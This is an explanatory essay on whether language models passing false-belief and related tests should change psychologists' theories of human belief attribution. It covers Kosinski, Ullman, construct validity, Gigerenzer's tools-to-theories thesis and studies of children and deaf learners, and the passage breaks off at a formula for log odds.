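# How studying language models changes researchers' theories of human cognition

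## How a study of a machine can change a theory of the mind

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings) that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text, and often train further to follow instructions. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers now study these models using tests and concepts that their fields developed for people. The results have led some researchers to change their accounts of how children learn to attribute beliefs, whether grammar is innate, why some words take longer to read than others, and what it is to understand or believe something. Researchers disagree about whether they learned anything about people from those changes or only changed the meaning of a word to fit what the machines do.

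A well-known case began with a test in which young children hear a story about a character with a mistaken belief and must say what the character thinks or will do. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave eleven language models new stories of this kind. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to finish a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what she has found. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered "chocolate", and over the whole set it did about as well as six-year-olds. Developmental psychologists treat success on such stories as evidence of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. In a reply to the study's first version, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman restated Kosinski's conclusion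 as a dilemma: either the standard tests are valid and models now have theory of mind, or models lack it and psychologists must re-examine and perhaps scrap the tests they use on people.

Ullman thought the dilemma was false, because a test can work well for people and still be poor evidence about a machine. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) illustrate this with a robot in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks a child's or an animal's forehead with a red dot and shows it a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead, it presumably recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for children. The logic is sound, though the comparison settles less about GPT-4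 than it may seem to. The engineer knows the robot's rule because he or she wrote it. Nobody wrote a rule for false-belief stories into GPT-4, so researchers have to find out how it gets its answers.

### Construct, test and theory

Psychologists call theory of mind a construct, which is a psychological property that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from tests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) uses a more everyday example, reasoning ability. The construct is what people have in mind when they call a colleague a sharp reasoner. A test of it might ask for the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. A theory of it would explain how people find the answer, and why those who are good at finding it tend to have good working memory too. A pupil who has memorized the sequence will write 21 without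 reasoning, so the question doesn't measure that pupil's reasoning ability, but this is no reason to doubt that reasoning exists or to give up a theory of how the other pupils do it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Freiesleben distinguishes three accounts of what this requires, which lead to different ways of judging a model that passes a test. For Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955), a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations, so a researcher would check whether a model's score on false-belief stories is related to its other scores as the theory predicts. Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane asked whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Denny Borsboom's account is the most demanding, because it requires that the construct really exist in the test-taker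 and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. On this account, correct answers are not enough without some knowledge of what goes on inside the model. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because researchers can apply it without first settling whether a model really has a capacity.

A surprising result from a model can lead researchers to change the test, the theory of how people do the task, or the meaning of the concept. After reviewers criticised the early versions, Kosinski changed the test by adding control stories in which the character's belief is true, so that a model could not pass by always assuming that the character is wrong. Such controls improve the test but do not change any claim about how children think.

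Chandra Sripada, a professor of psychiatry and philosophy at the University of Michigan, studies the division between fast, automatic thinking and slower, more deliberate thinking. For example, someone asked to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue feels drawn to the practised response of reading the word. Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that Sripada used to think evolution had shaped this division and that it was essentially hard-wired. Sripada changed this view after language models, which had only learned to predict words, turned out to have something like the same division. The evidence is still thin. A network that acquires the division through training shows at most that training can produce it, and people might acquire it some other way. Sripada plans to collect human data, which the argument lacks, by scanning people's brains during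 such tasks and comparing the patterns with the models'.

Hu and colleagues point out that "has theory of mind" can mean that a model gives the same answers as people, or that it reaches them by the same computation. Some researchers use a still narrower meaning, in which the computation must work like a theory, representing how mental states cause actions and using this to infer mental states from actions. Test scores can show that a model has theory of mind in the first sense, but they aren't enough to decide whether it does in the other two. The choice of meaning therefore affects whether a model counts as having theory of mind, even if all the facts about children stay the same.

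### Sharpening and redefinition

Here, sharpening means making a concept or theory more precise in a way that tells us something new about people. Redefinition means changing a concept so that models count, or do not count, as having the property. A proposal can begin as redefinition and become sharpening. The distinction between matching people's answers and matching their computations is so far a point about words, but it will become sharpening if it leads someone to find out which computation four-year-olds use. Redefinition can also be sensible in itself, as it would be to tighten the definition of self-recognition to exclude the robot with the programmed arm.

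Ideas can move from theories of mind to machines and back, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, describe how the concept of calculation did both. In the Enlightenment, skill at calculation was a mark of intelligence. Then, during the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous mathematical tables by dividing the labour so finely that 70 or 80 unskilled people could do most of it by adding and subtracting. Charles Babbage set out to replace such workers with machinery. Calculation came to look mechanical, and the intelligence test that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised in 1905 included none. A century separates Prony's tables from Binet's test, so it is hard to check whether one change caused the other. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon brought calculation back into the theory of intelligence,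 in the wider form of information processing, and announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman called such language irresponsible unless its users said carefully what they meant. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell answered that they meant what everyone means when speaking of humans. Recent disputes about machines are much like this one.

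Three questions help to tell sharpening from redefinition in a particular case:

1. Did researchers state the new criterion before they saw the result?
2. Do they apply it to people as well?
3. Did it lead to a new finding about people?

Timing matters because, once a result is known, someone can nearly always find a requirement that the model meets or misses. A criterion proposed after the result deserves more suspicion, but it may still be right, since a surprising result can expose a weakness that the test had all along.

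Applying the criterion to people helps researchers avoid setting a standard that only machines have to meet. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to rule out simpler explanations of a model's success, such as learned associations. This requirement does not single out machines, because researchers who study animals and children have long worked under it.

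A new finding about people matters most and is the hardest to get from a model alone. Ong (2024) notes in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* that the same experiment in which a model answers a question can be used to support a claim about the model or about human cognition. The claim about human cognition needs further assumptions.

### Statistics and the computer as theories of the mind

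Psychologists had turned their instruments into theories of the mind long before language models existed. In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that scientists draw new concepts and metaphors for their theories from the tools they use every day, and that their colleagues accept those theories because they know the same tools. His main evidence concerns statistical tools.

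Take the question of how a person detects a faint tone. Since the early nineteenth century, psychologists had answered in terms of a threshold: the listener hears the tone if its effect on the nervous system is large enough. Around 1955 W. P. Tanner, John Swets and others proposed that the listener works like a statistician who is testing a hypothesis by the method of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Given some sensory input x, the brain computes a likelihood ratio,

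L(x) = p(x | tone and noise) / p(x | noise alone),

and the listener says "yes" if L(x) is above a criterion. Where the criterion lies depends on the costs of the two possible errors, hearing a tone that is not there (a false alarm) and failing to hear one that is (a miss). The theory therefore separates how sensitive a listener is from how willing the listener is to say "yes", which a fixed threshold could not do. It also led experimenters to collect a new kind of data, since they now had a reason to record false alarms as well as misses. The data did not come first. Tanner and Swets conceded that their theory "appears to be inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data".

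Harold Kelley similarly proposed in 1967 that ordinary people work out the causes of everyday events by a method much like analysis of variance. This statistical technique, which about 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology used at the time, tests whether a factor makes a difference by comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them. Earlier researchers had shown people moving dots that seemed to push or chase each other. Kelley's followers instead told participants how often events occurred, because an analysis of variance requires that kind of information.

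To show that familiarity with the tools mattered, Gigerenzer looks at the period before psychologists had it. He dates their general adoption of statistical inference to about 1955, by which time more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in leading journals relied on it. In 1927 Louis Thurstone had published a model of perceptual judgement with the same formal structure as the later detection theory, but neither he nor his followers took the small further step of giving the perceiver a decision criterion. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik described the perceiver as an intuitive statistician who computes correlations. Experimental psychologists, who left correlations to a rival branch of the field, mostly rejected the idea, and one of them, Ernest Hilgard, wrote that "correlation is an instrument of the devil". Gigerenzer knew of only one case in which the idea was missed and one in which it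 was rejected, and two cases cannot rule out other reasons for the timing. Gentner and Grudin offer some independent support in *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*. They went through the metaphors for mental phenomena in a leading American psychology journal from the 1890s onwards and found that the kinds of metaphor changed over time. The change in metaphors is therefore well supported, but the claim that tools drove it is more of a conjecture.

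In 1991 Gigerenzer mentioned the computer only briefly, as another case to study. He and Goldstein later did that study, with the benefit of Herbert Simon's comments on it. Simon learned to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954, and later that summer began to see both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Most psychologists took much longer. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, but 56 of those hours were spent on debugging and maintenance, and as late as 1969 the centre was doing no simulations of thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein credit the personal computer with the eventual change. Their dates fit loosely, since Simon estimated that the number of researchers at Carnegie Mellon working in the new way doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, and the first Apple machines went on sale only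 in 1976. Simon accepted most of the account but found it "a bit too one-sided". He said that only people who already wondered how to describe humans as information processors could have seen that use for a computer. He also denied that the computer was a metaphor. To him, a program that simulated human thought was a psychological theory, just as a set of equations can be a theory in physics.

Gigerenzer complains that psychologists carried over habits of use along with the mathematics, "Trojan horse fashion". One habit was to treat statistics as if it gave a single right answer to every problem. In a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 15 per cent of a city's cabs are Blue and the rest Green, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. If the starting probability is 15 per cent, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 0.15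 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41, that the cab was Blue. The typical participant said 0.80, which Tversky and Kahneman called an error. But the share of Blue cabs in the city need not be the right starting probability for cabs in accidents, and a statistician who began with even odds would also arrive at 0.80.

Another habit was to treat probability as having only one meaning. When people say they are 100 per cent certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions, they are right only about 80 per cent of the time. Psychologists had attributed this overconfidence to flaws in memory or motivation. But when Gigerenzer and his colleagues also asked participants how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, the overestimate disappeared for 80 to 90 per cent of them. Asking for frequencies has a similar effect in the case of Linda, a fictional woman who is described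 in a way that suggests she is a feminist. Most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible if "probable" has its mathematical sense. When Klaus Fiedler asked instead how many of 100 such women would be bank tellers and how many would be feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell from 77 to 27 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar drop but treated it as an exception and kept their view.

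Gigerenzer still welcomed theories that begin as tools. "Good ideas are hard to come by", he wrote, and one should be grateful for them whatever their origin. Detection theory would do well on the question about new findings, since it led psychologists to measure something about listeners that they had not measured before. Gigerenzer's own criticism also produced a new finding. By asking what psychologists had carried over from their statistics, he and others learned that people judge single cases and frequencies differently.

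Unlike older tools such as analysis of variance, language models can be given the same psychological tests as people. The nearest precedent is the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that Newell and Simon treated as an experimental subject. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, warn of a circle that can form when a tool inspires a theory and then produces the data that support it. Researchers can easily enter this circle by accident with language models, because the models learn from text that people wrote, some of which probably describes the tests themselves. A model's answers could therefore agree with people's even if the two arrived at them in different ways.

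## The false-belief test after language models passed it

Psychologists had used false-belief tests on children for about forty years before a language model passed one. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first test in 1983, and most later versions follow one of two plots.

In an unexpected-transfer story, someone moves something while a character is away. Kosinski used one in which John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. Mark then moves the cat to a box, closes the box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Readers know the cat is in the box, and have to set that knowledge aside to predict that John will look in the basket. Most three-year-olds say he will look in the box.

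In an unexpected-contents story, a container's label doesn't match what is inside, such as Sam's bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Kosinski gave the models two unfinished sentences about the bag, in separate runs. In one, Sam has opened the bag and can see what it is full of, which checks whether the model has kept track of the real contents. In the other, she hasn't looked inside and tells a friend what she has found.

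A model can get both John and Sam right by always assuming that the character is mistaken, though not by always reporting the facts, so Kosinski added true-belief controls. In these, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones and tells her to ignore the label. Each of the 40 tasks had eight scenarios: the false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief is true, and the same four with popcorn and chocolate (or basket and box) swapped. Each scenario had two sentences to finish, so a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task.

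The small and early models among the eleven solved none of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent (90 per cent of the contents tasks and 60 per cent of the transfer tasks). The comparison with six-year-olds uses children's averages from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. It is rough because those children did not have to get 16 answers right to earn a point.

Kosinski took two other results as signs that GPT-4 was following the characters' beliefs. First, Kosinski gave GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time. GPT-4's probability of answering that John would look in the basket rose to about 100 per cent once John had put the cat there, and stayed at that level after Mark moved the cat. Researchers can't run this experiment on a child, because the child would remember the previous attempt. Second, the models' scores on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.98, which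 Kosinski attributes to a single underlying ability. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language skills would improve together over that range.

### How Kosinski's claim changed

In the first version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of the tasks, a level comparable to that of nine-year-olds. Those tasks included the swapped stories but not the true-belief controls. When Kosinski revised the stories at the reviewers' request, GPT-3.5's score fell to 60 per cent, and with the controls it fell to 20 per cent, below the average for three-year-olds. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95 to 75 per cent.

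As Kosinski revised the paper, some of the wording became more cautious and some became bolder. In February 2023, Kosinski suggested that a "ToM-like ability" (ToM is short for theory of mind) may have "spontaneously emerged" as language skills improved. By the last version of the preprint, in November 2024, Kosinski had made the title neutral but dropped "-like" from the abstract, suggesting that theory of mind itself may have spontaneously emerged. In the journal's abstract, Kosinski went back to "ToM-like ability" and wrote that it may have emerged as "an unintended by-product".

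Kosinski made a bigger change to what he said about people. In 2023 he wrote that GPT-3.5 may have solved the tasks without theory of mind, by using unknown regularities in language. If so, psychologists would have to re-examine the tasks and the decades of research based on them, because "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?" In a February 2024 draft, he replaced this passage with a long thought experiment about an artificial replica of a Chinese speaker's brain, and he left readers to decide whether current models already deserve credit for a mind. Other people went on discussing the argument about children's tests that he had removed.

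### Small changes to the stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman changed the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each. In the popcorn story, the bag is transparent, Sam cannot read, a friend she believes has told her what is in the bag, or Sam filled the bag and wrote the misleading label herself. In the cat story, the containers are transparent, the cat sits on them instead of in them, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, or the question asks where Mark, who moved the cat, thinks it is. GPT-3.5 still attributed a false belief in all eight cases. In the last one, it gave a probability of 99 per cent to the answer that Mark thinks the cat is where John left it.

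The results were not quite uniform. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 wrongly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", but correctly preferred "popcorn" after "She loves eating". Ullman had at first reported an error on the second prompt too, and traced the difference to a stray double space. If one extra space can change the answer, that supports Ullman's view that GPT-3.5's success was fragile, but it is also a reason not to conclude much from any single prompt.

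Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model fails. Ullman's answer to this kind of objection was that if a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would credit it with 99 per cent of multiplication, since the failure suggests that it had memorised the easy answers. GPT-3.5's score later collapsed under Kosinski's own controls, which shows that Ullman was largely right about that model. Those controls resemble some of Ullman's alterations, and GPT-4 passed them in the popcorn story. In the version where the cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 had Sam report popcorn in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 completions.

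Kosinski's other objection was that a model may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding minds. Poor children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was, and GPT-3.5 may not have understood transparency. People may fail for such reasons too, and Ullman had simply assumed that they would find the altered stories easy. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared several models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Hu and colleagues point out that the human participants also did worse on altered stories, although the models did significantly worse than the people.

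This weakens the inference from failing an altered story to having no theory of mind, since hardly anyone would draw that conclusion about an adult. Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might fail. The altered stories contain more information, and some require physical reasoning as well as reasoning about beliefs. The wording can also give readers a hint that a child watching puppets would not get. If a story mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in the bag, readers may suppose that the writer had a reason to mention it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

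Strachan and colleagues' results on faux pas show that a test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. The stories contain a tactless remark, and one of the questions is whether the speaker knew the fact that made it tactless. GPT-4 did badly, while a LLaMA2 model from Meta did better than people. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory. It may have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. GPT-4 had identified the likely answer but did not commit to it.

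### Three meanings and a robot

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind comes from three different meanings of the phrase. It can mean that a model gives the same answers as people, that it also uses the same computation to reach them, or that this computation is also theory-like. A theory-like computation would infer the mental causes of an action. For example, it would infer from John walking to the basket that he believes the cat is inside.

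The evidence that language models have theory of mind is mostly about the answers they give, while the evidence against it comes mostly from altered stories, which researchers use to test whether the models' computation is like ours. Both sides could be right, because a model could give the same answers as people through a different computation. Hu and colleagues want researchers to test for the computation, because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

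Psychologists have not settled whether people use a theory to understand each other. Some think we simulate other people by asking what we would do in their place, and others think we read some mental states fairly directly from what we see. If either view were the whole truth, adults would lack theory of mind in the strictest sense while passing every test of it. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the middle sense in terms of whatever computation people turn out to use.

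They use the robot that passes the mirror test without recognising itself to argue against Kosinski's dilemma. Ullman had made the same point in 2023 with a sensor that plays a recorded "have a nice day" whenever someone walks past. We may ignore the recording, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words, because we know something about how each came to produce the greeting. Psychologists also know something about children apart from their test scores, such as that they learn from far less language than a model does.

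This defeats the dilemma as Ullman stated it, but a weaker form of Kosinski's original question remains. Hu and colleagues themselves describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens, and children know that too. No child could be using the robot's rule, but a child and a model might both be able to use a regularity in language or everyday life. Experiments are needed to find out whether children do use such regularities, and Sean Trott and colleagues have tried to measure how well someone could do on false-belief tests through exposure to language alone.

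### Testing for a causal model

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test for the theory-like computation itself. They expect a theory of mind to have three properties, none of which requires the model to reason as people do. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict what someone will do. It should be abstract, working the same way for fruit as for films. And it should be consistent, so that its predictions of actions from mental states agree with its inferences from actions back to mental states.

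To test coherence, the researchers invented a scenario in which Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in them, likes at least one of the fruits, and must choose which container to open. It makes sense for him to walk to the basket only if he believes that the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its answers agreed best with a rule-based program that uses beliefs, desires and costs, and less well with versions that leave some of these out. The test was easy, because "the box" is the right answer 85 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's answers fitted the full program better than they fitted one that always chose the box.

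The researchers then replaced the fruit with films and walking with waiting. At a festival, one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the visitor has beliefs about their genres and likes or dislikes each genre. Every case in the fruit version has a counterpart in the film version. GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to infer mental states from actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two versions (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18).

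The check of consistency uses Bayes's rule. Let m be the mental state to be inferred, a the action, and n the other mental states that the model already knows about. Then

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m).

If GPT-4o assigns a probability to Jason walking to the basket given each possible desire, those probabilities determine what it should infer about his desires when he does walk there. Its actual inferences did not match. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, in which they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred and tested whether it predicted the action Jason had taken. It predicted the other action often enough to fall short of the near-perfect score they required.

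This kind of inconsistency is their most persuasive result because it is between GPT-4o's own answers and does not depend on any view about how people reason.

The comparison between the two worlds is weaker. Walking fifty steps for an apple takes little effort, but many people would not wait an hour and a half for a film they prefer, so someone with a good theory of mind might make different predictions in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1 and report no human scores to support that expectation. They also tested only one model, in November 2024.

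### Newer models

Reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, do better on the stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 Mini and a version of Claude. All four got the standard transfer story right. The researchers wrote new altered stories based on Ullman's principles, because the models might have read his originals in training.

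| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong belief (Ullman) | Four reasoning models: average score from 0 to 1 (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent bag | 95% | 0.94 |
| Character cannot read the label | 98% | 0.81 |
| A trusted friend has told the character | 97% | 0.94 |
| Character filled and labelled the container | 87% | 0.88 |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 0.13 |
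| Object sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 |
| Character hears by phone about the move | 97% | 1 |

In both remaining failures, the character could see the object on coming back. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. Pang and colleagues had proposed that a similar error with a transparent container would indicate that a model had been trained on the standard tests. De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. It is also possible that Claude's answer was about the moment before Adu looks around. In Claude's retelling, Adu simply comes back from school, and a reader who imagines that moment might give the same answer. The researchers gave these stories only to models,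 so it is hard to tell how many people would.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of ability. One of their examples is Jake, who puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked "Why?" That fits their conclusion, but the question may also have served as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

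Games let researchers study the computation without relying on stories that a model may have seen. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play repeatedly against computer opponents. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents ranged from one that did not reason about the other player to one that took account of what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 won more than people did against every opponent. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse, and people did not reliably adapt to the most sophisticated one.

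Sohail and colleagues then fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices, as psychologists do with human players. In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. The same model fitted both people and GPT-5 best in this game, one in which players consider how their own choices will influence the opponent. However, simulations from the fitted model reproduced how often people switched between working and shirking, but not how often GPT-5 did. In rock-paper-scissors, different models fitted people and GPT-5 best. So GPT-5 plays as though it is reasoning about its opponent, but it may not be reasoning the way people do.

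GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in any of these studies. OpenAI and others have since released stronger models, which may no longer fail the tests with transparent containers.

### Is the demand for a computation new?

Psychologists questioned what the false-belief test measures long before language models passed it. In 2000, Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that passing takes abilities other than theory of mind, and that a child can have theory of mind without being able to reason about false beliefs. In Kosinski's terms, they had already concluded, for reasons unrelated to machines, that psychologists should rethink the test.

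In 2020, François Quesque and Yves Rossetti set out two conditions for a valid test, which de Haan and colleagues summarise. Test-takers must have to attribute a mental state that differs from their own, and no simpler process can account for their success. The false-belief story meets the first condition but fails the second, because assuming that characters are always wrong also leads to the right answer. The true-belief controls rule out that process, but on their own they would fail the first condition, because anyone who just reports where the cat is will pass. Kosinski was therefore right to require a model to pass both.

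Researchers who study animals have argued about simpler processes for even longer. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. Sceptics replied that an ape might only have learned which visible cues predict what another animal will do. Pang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment designed to avoid this difficulty. Chimpanzees had to use their own experience of looking through an object to work out what a competitor could see through it.

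The idea that theory of mind is literally a theory is not new either. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended it in 1992, but as a claim about how children think. Nobody required a four-year-old to show coherence, abstractness and consistency before crediting the child with theory of mind. Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that the debate about primates has concerned which mental states the animals can represent, not these three features. So the requirement to rule out simpler explanations is decades older than language models, but the requirement to show a theory-like computation was added after models had passed the older tests. This timing is a reason to examine the newer requirement more carefully, but hardly a reason to reject it, since the idea behind it already existed.

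It is unclear whether people would meet the newer standards. Children of four to six who pass the standard story often fail when the character's belief is true. William Fabricius and colleagues argued in 2010 that many five-year-olds reason that a character who has not seen something does not know about it, and so will get it wrong. Kosinski's controls are designed to catch a similar shortcut. Psychologists still disagree about why children make these errors, but if Kosinski had scored six-year-olds by the 16-answer rule, they might well have done worse than GPT-4. Adults also make mistakes on altered stories and fail to adapt to a sophisticated opponent at rock-paper-scissors.

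These last two findings are about people, and researchers obtained them because they wanted a baseline for models. The findings are modest, and neither has led psychologists to a new theory of how people attribute beliefs. Psychologists could learn more by giving adults the experiment with fruit and films. If adults' predictions also differed between the two worlds, the standard that GPT-4o failed would be too strict. If their predictions matched, psychologists would have evidence that people use one set of principles in both worlds, which the false-belief test could not provide.

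## Whether exposure to language can teach belief attribution

Most children pass the false-belief test at four or five, and psychologists disagree about what makes this possible. One account is that people evolved much of the ability to attribute beliefs. Another is that children acquire it through social experience, as they play, quarrel and cooperate with others. A third is that children develop much of it through language, by hearing verbs like "think" and "know", talking with people who disagree with them, and learning sentences that report what somebody believes. These accounts are compatible, so the dispute is largely about how much each factor contributes.

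Support for a biological endowment for belief attribution comes mainly from studies of infants. *False belief understanding in deaf children* describes experiments that measure where children between 6 and 24 months look, and for how long, while a character acts on a false belief. The results suggest that the children already know what the character believes, which would mean that children need very little language to attribute beliefs. But de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, note that many laboratories have failed to repeat such findings. Infants might also be using a simpler rule, such as that people go to where they last saw an object.

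### The evidence from children

The de Villierses, two psychologists at Smith College, think sentences with complements matter most. A complement is a clause inside another clause, such as "that she baked the bread" in "Miriam said that she baked the bread". The whole sentence can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, because it only reports what she said. Three-year-olds have trouble with these sentences. If they hear that a woman said she found her slipper, when it was really a mouse, and someone asks what she said she found, they answer "a mouse".

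In an early study, Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers followed 28 preschoolers for a year and found that children understood complements before false beliefs, the opposite of what they had expected. The 2025 study tested 258 children at the beginning and end of a school year. At the beginning, vocabulary, understanding of complements and the ability to suppress an obvious response all helped predict how well a child reasoned about false beliefs. By the end, understanding of complements was the main direct predictor. This result is a correlation, but when other researchers trained children on complements with verbs like "say", the children's false-belief reasoning improved.

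Deaf children provide a different kind of evidence, because many of them have a normal social life but little access to language. Those with hearing parents often learn language late, and they also pass false-belief tests late, even when the tests use pictures and almost no words. *Emotion recognition and false belief in deaf or hard-of-hearing preschool children* summarises studies in which deaf children who sign from birth do about as well as hearing children. Deaf pupils in Nicaragua invented a sign language at boarding schools. Its first users had no full grammar for expressing other people's perspectives, and some of them failed a nonverbal false-belief test even as adults.

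*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* is about deaf adults who never learned an established language and use gestures they developed at home. They could work out how an object looked to someone else and reason about a photograph that no longer matched the scene, but years of watching other people had not given them an understanding of false beliefs. This is difficult to explain if social experience alone is enough to develop that understanding.

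Other findings fit the language account less well. Cantonese-speaking children do not seem to need complements to reason about false beliefs. General language ability was a better predictor than complements in 10 of 18 studies that compared them. A study described in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* found that deaf young adults who had signed from birth did no better than other deaf participants on advanced tests, though the group was small and the tests probably relied on written language.

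### What a text-only learner can show

Studies of children can show that language helps them learn to attribute beliefs, but not that it is enough, because every child who hears language also has a body, a family and whatever evolution provided. A language model has only text. If it can infer from a story what a character believes, text is enough, in principle, to reach that level of performance, though people might do it in another way. Failure is harder to interpret, because the text may lack something necessary or the model may be a poor learner.

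In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this with GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model before ChatGPT. They wrote new stories so that GPT-3 could not have read them in training. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is in the kitchen. The last sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the participant supplies the missing word. They wrote 12 such stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages.

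GPT-3 chose the right place 74.5 per cent of the time and people 82.7 per cent. The human figure is for the 613 participants left after the researchers excluded others, including 513 who failed to say correctly where the object had been at the start and end. With inattentive participants included, people scored 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3. People therefore outscored GPT-3 only after the exclusions, which seem reasonable because most of the wrong answers to those checks named neither place.

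Calling GPT-3 a text-only learner is also questionable, because OpenAI had trained this version further to follow instructions. When the researchers let the models produce their own word, this version scored 73.4 per cent, while the large version trained only to predict text scored 60.4 per cent. Guessing between the two places would score 50 per cent. More than half of GPT-3's success above chance may therefore have come from the further training, which goes beyond the ordinary exposure to language that the hypothesis is about.

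### Forty-one models

OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-3 and never published its training data. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 41 models whose weights anyone can download, using the same 192 passages and comparing the models with the same 613 people. The models came from five families, including Meta's Llama 3 and OLMo 2. OLMo 2's training data is also public. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) searched that data and did not find the passages.

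The researchers measured each model's preference as log odds, the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities:

log odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location).

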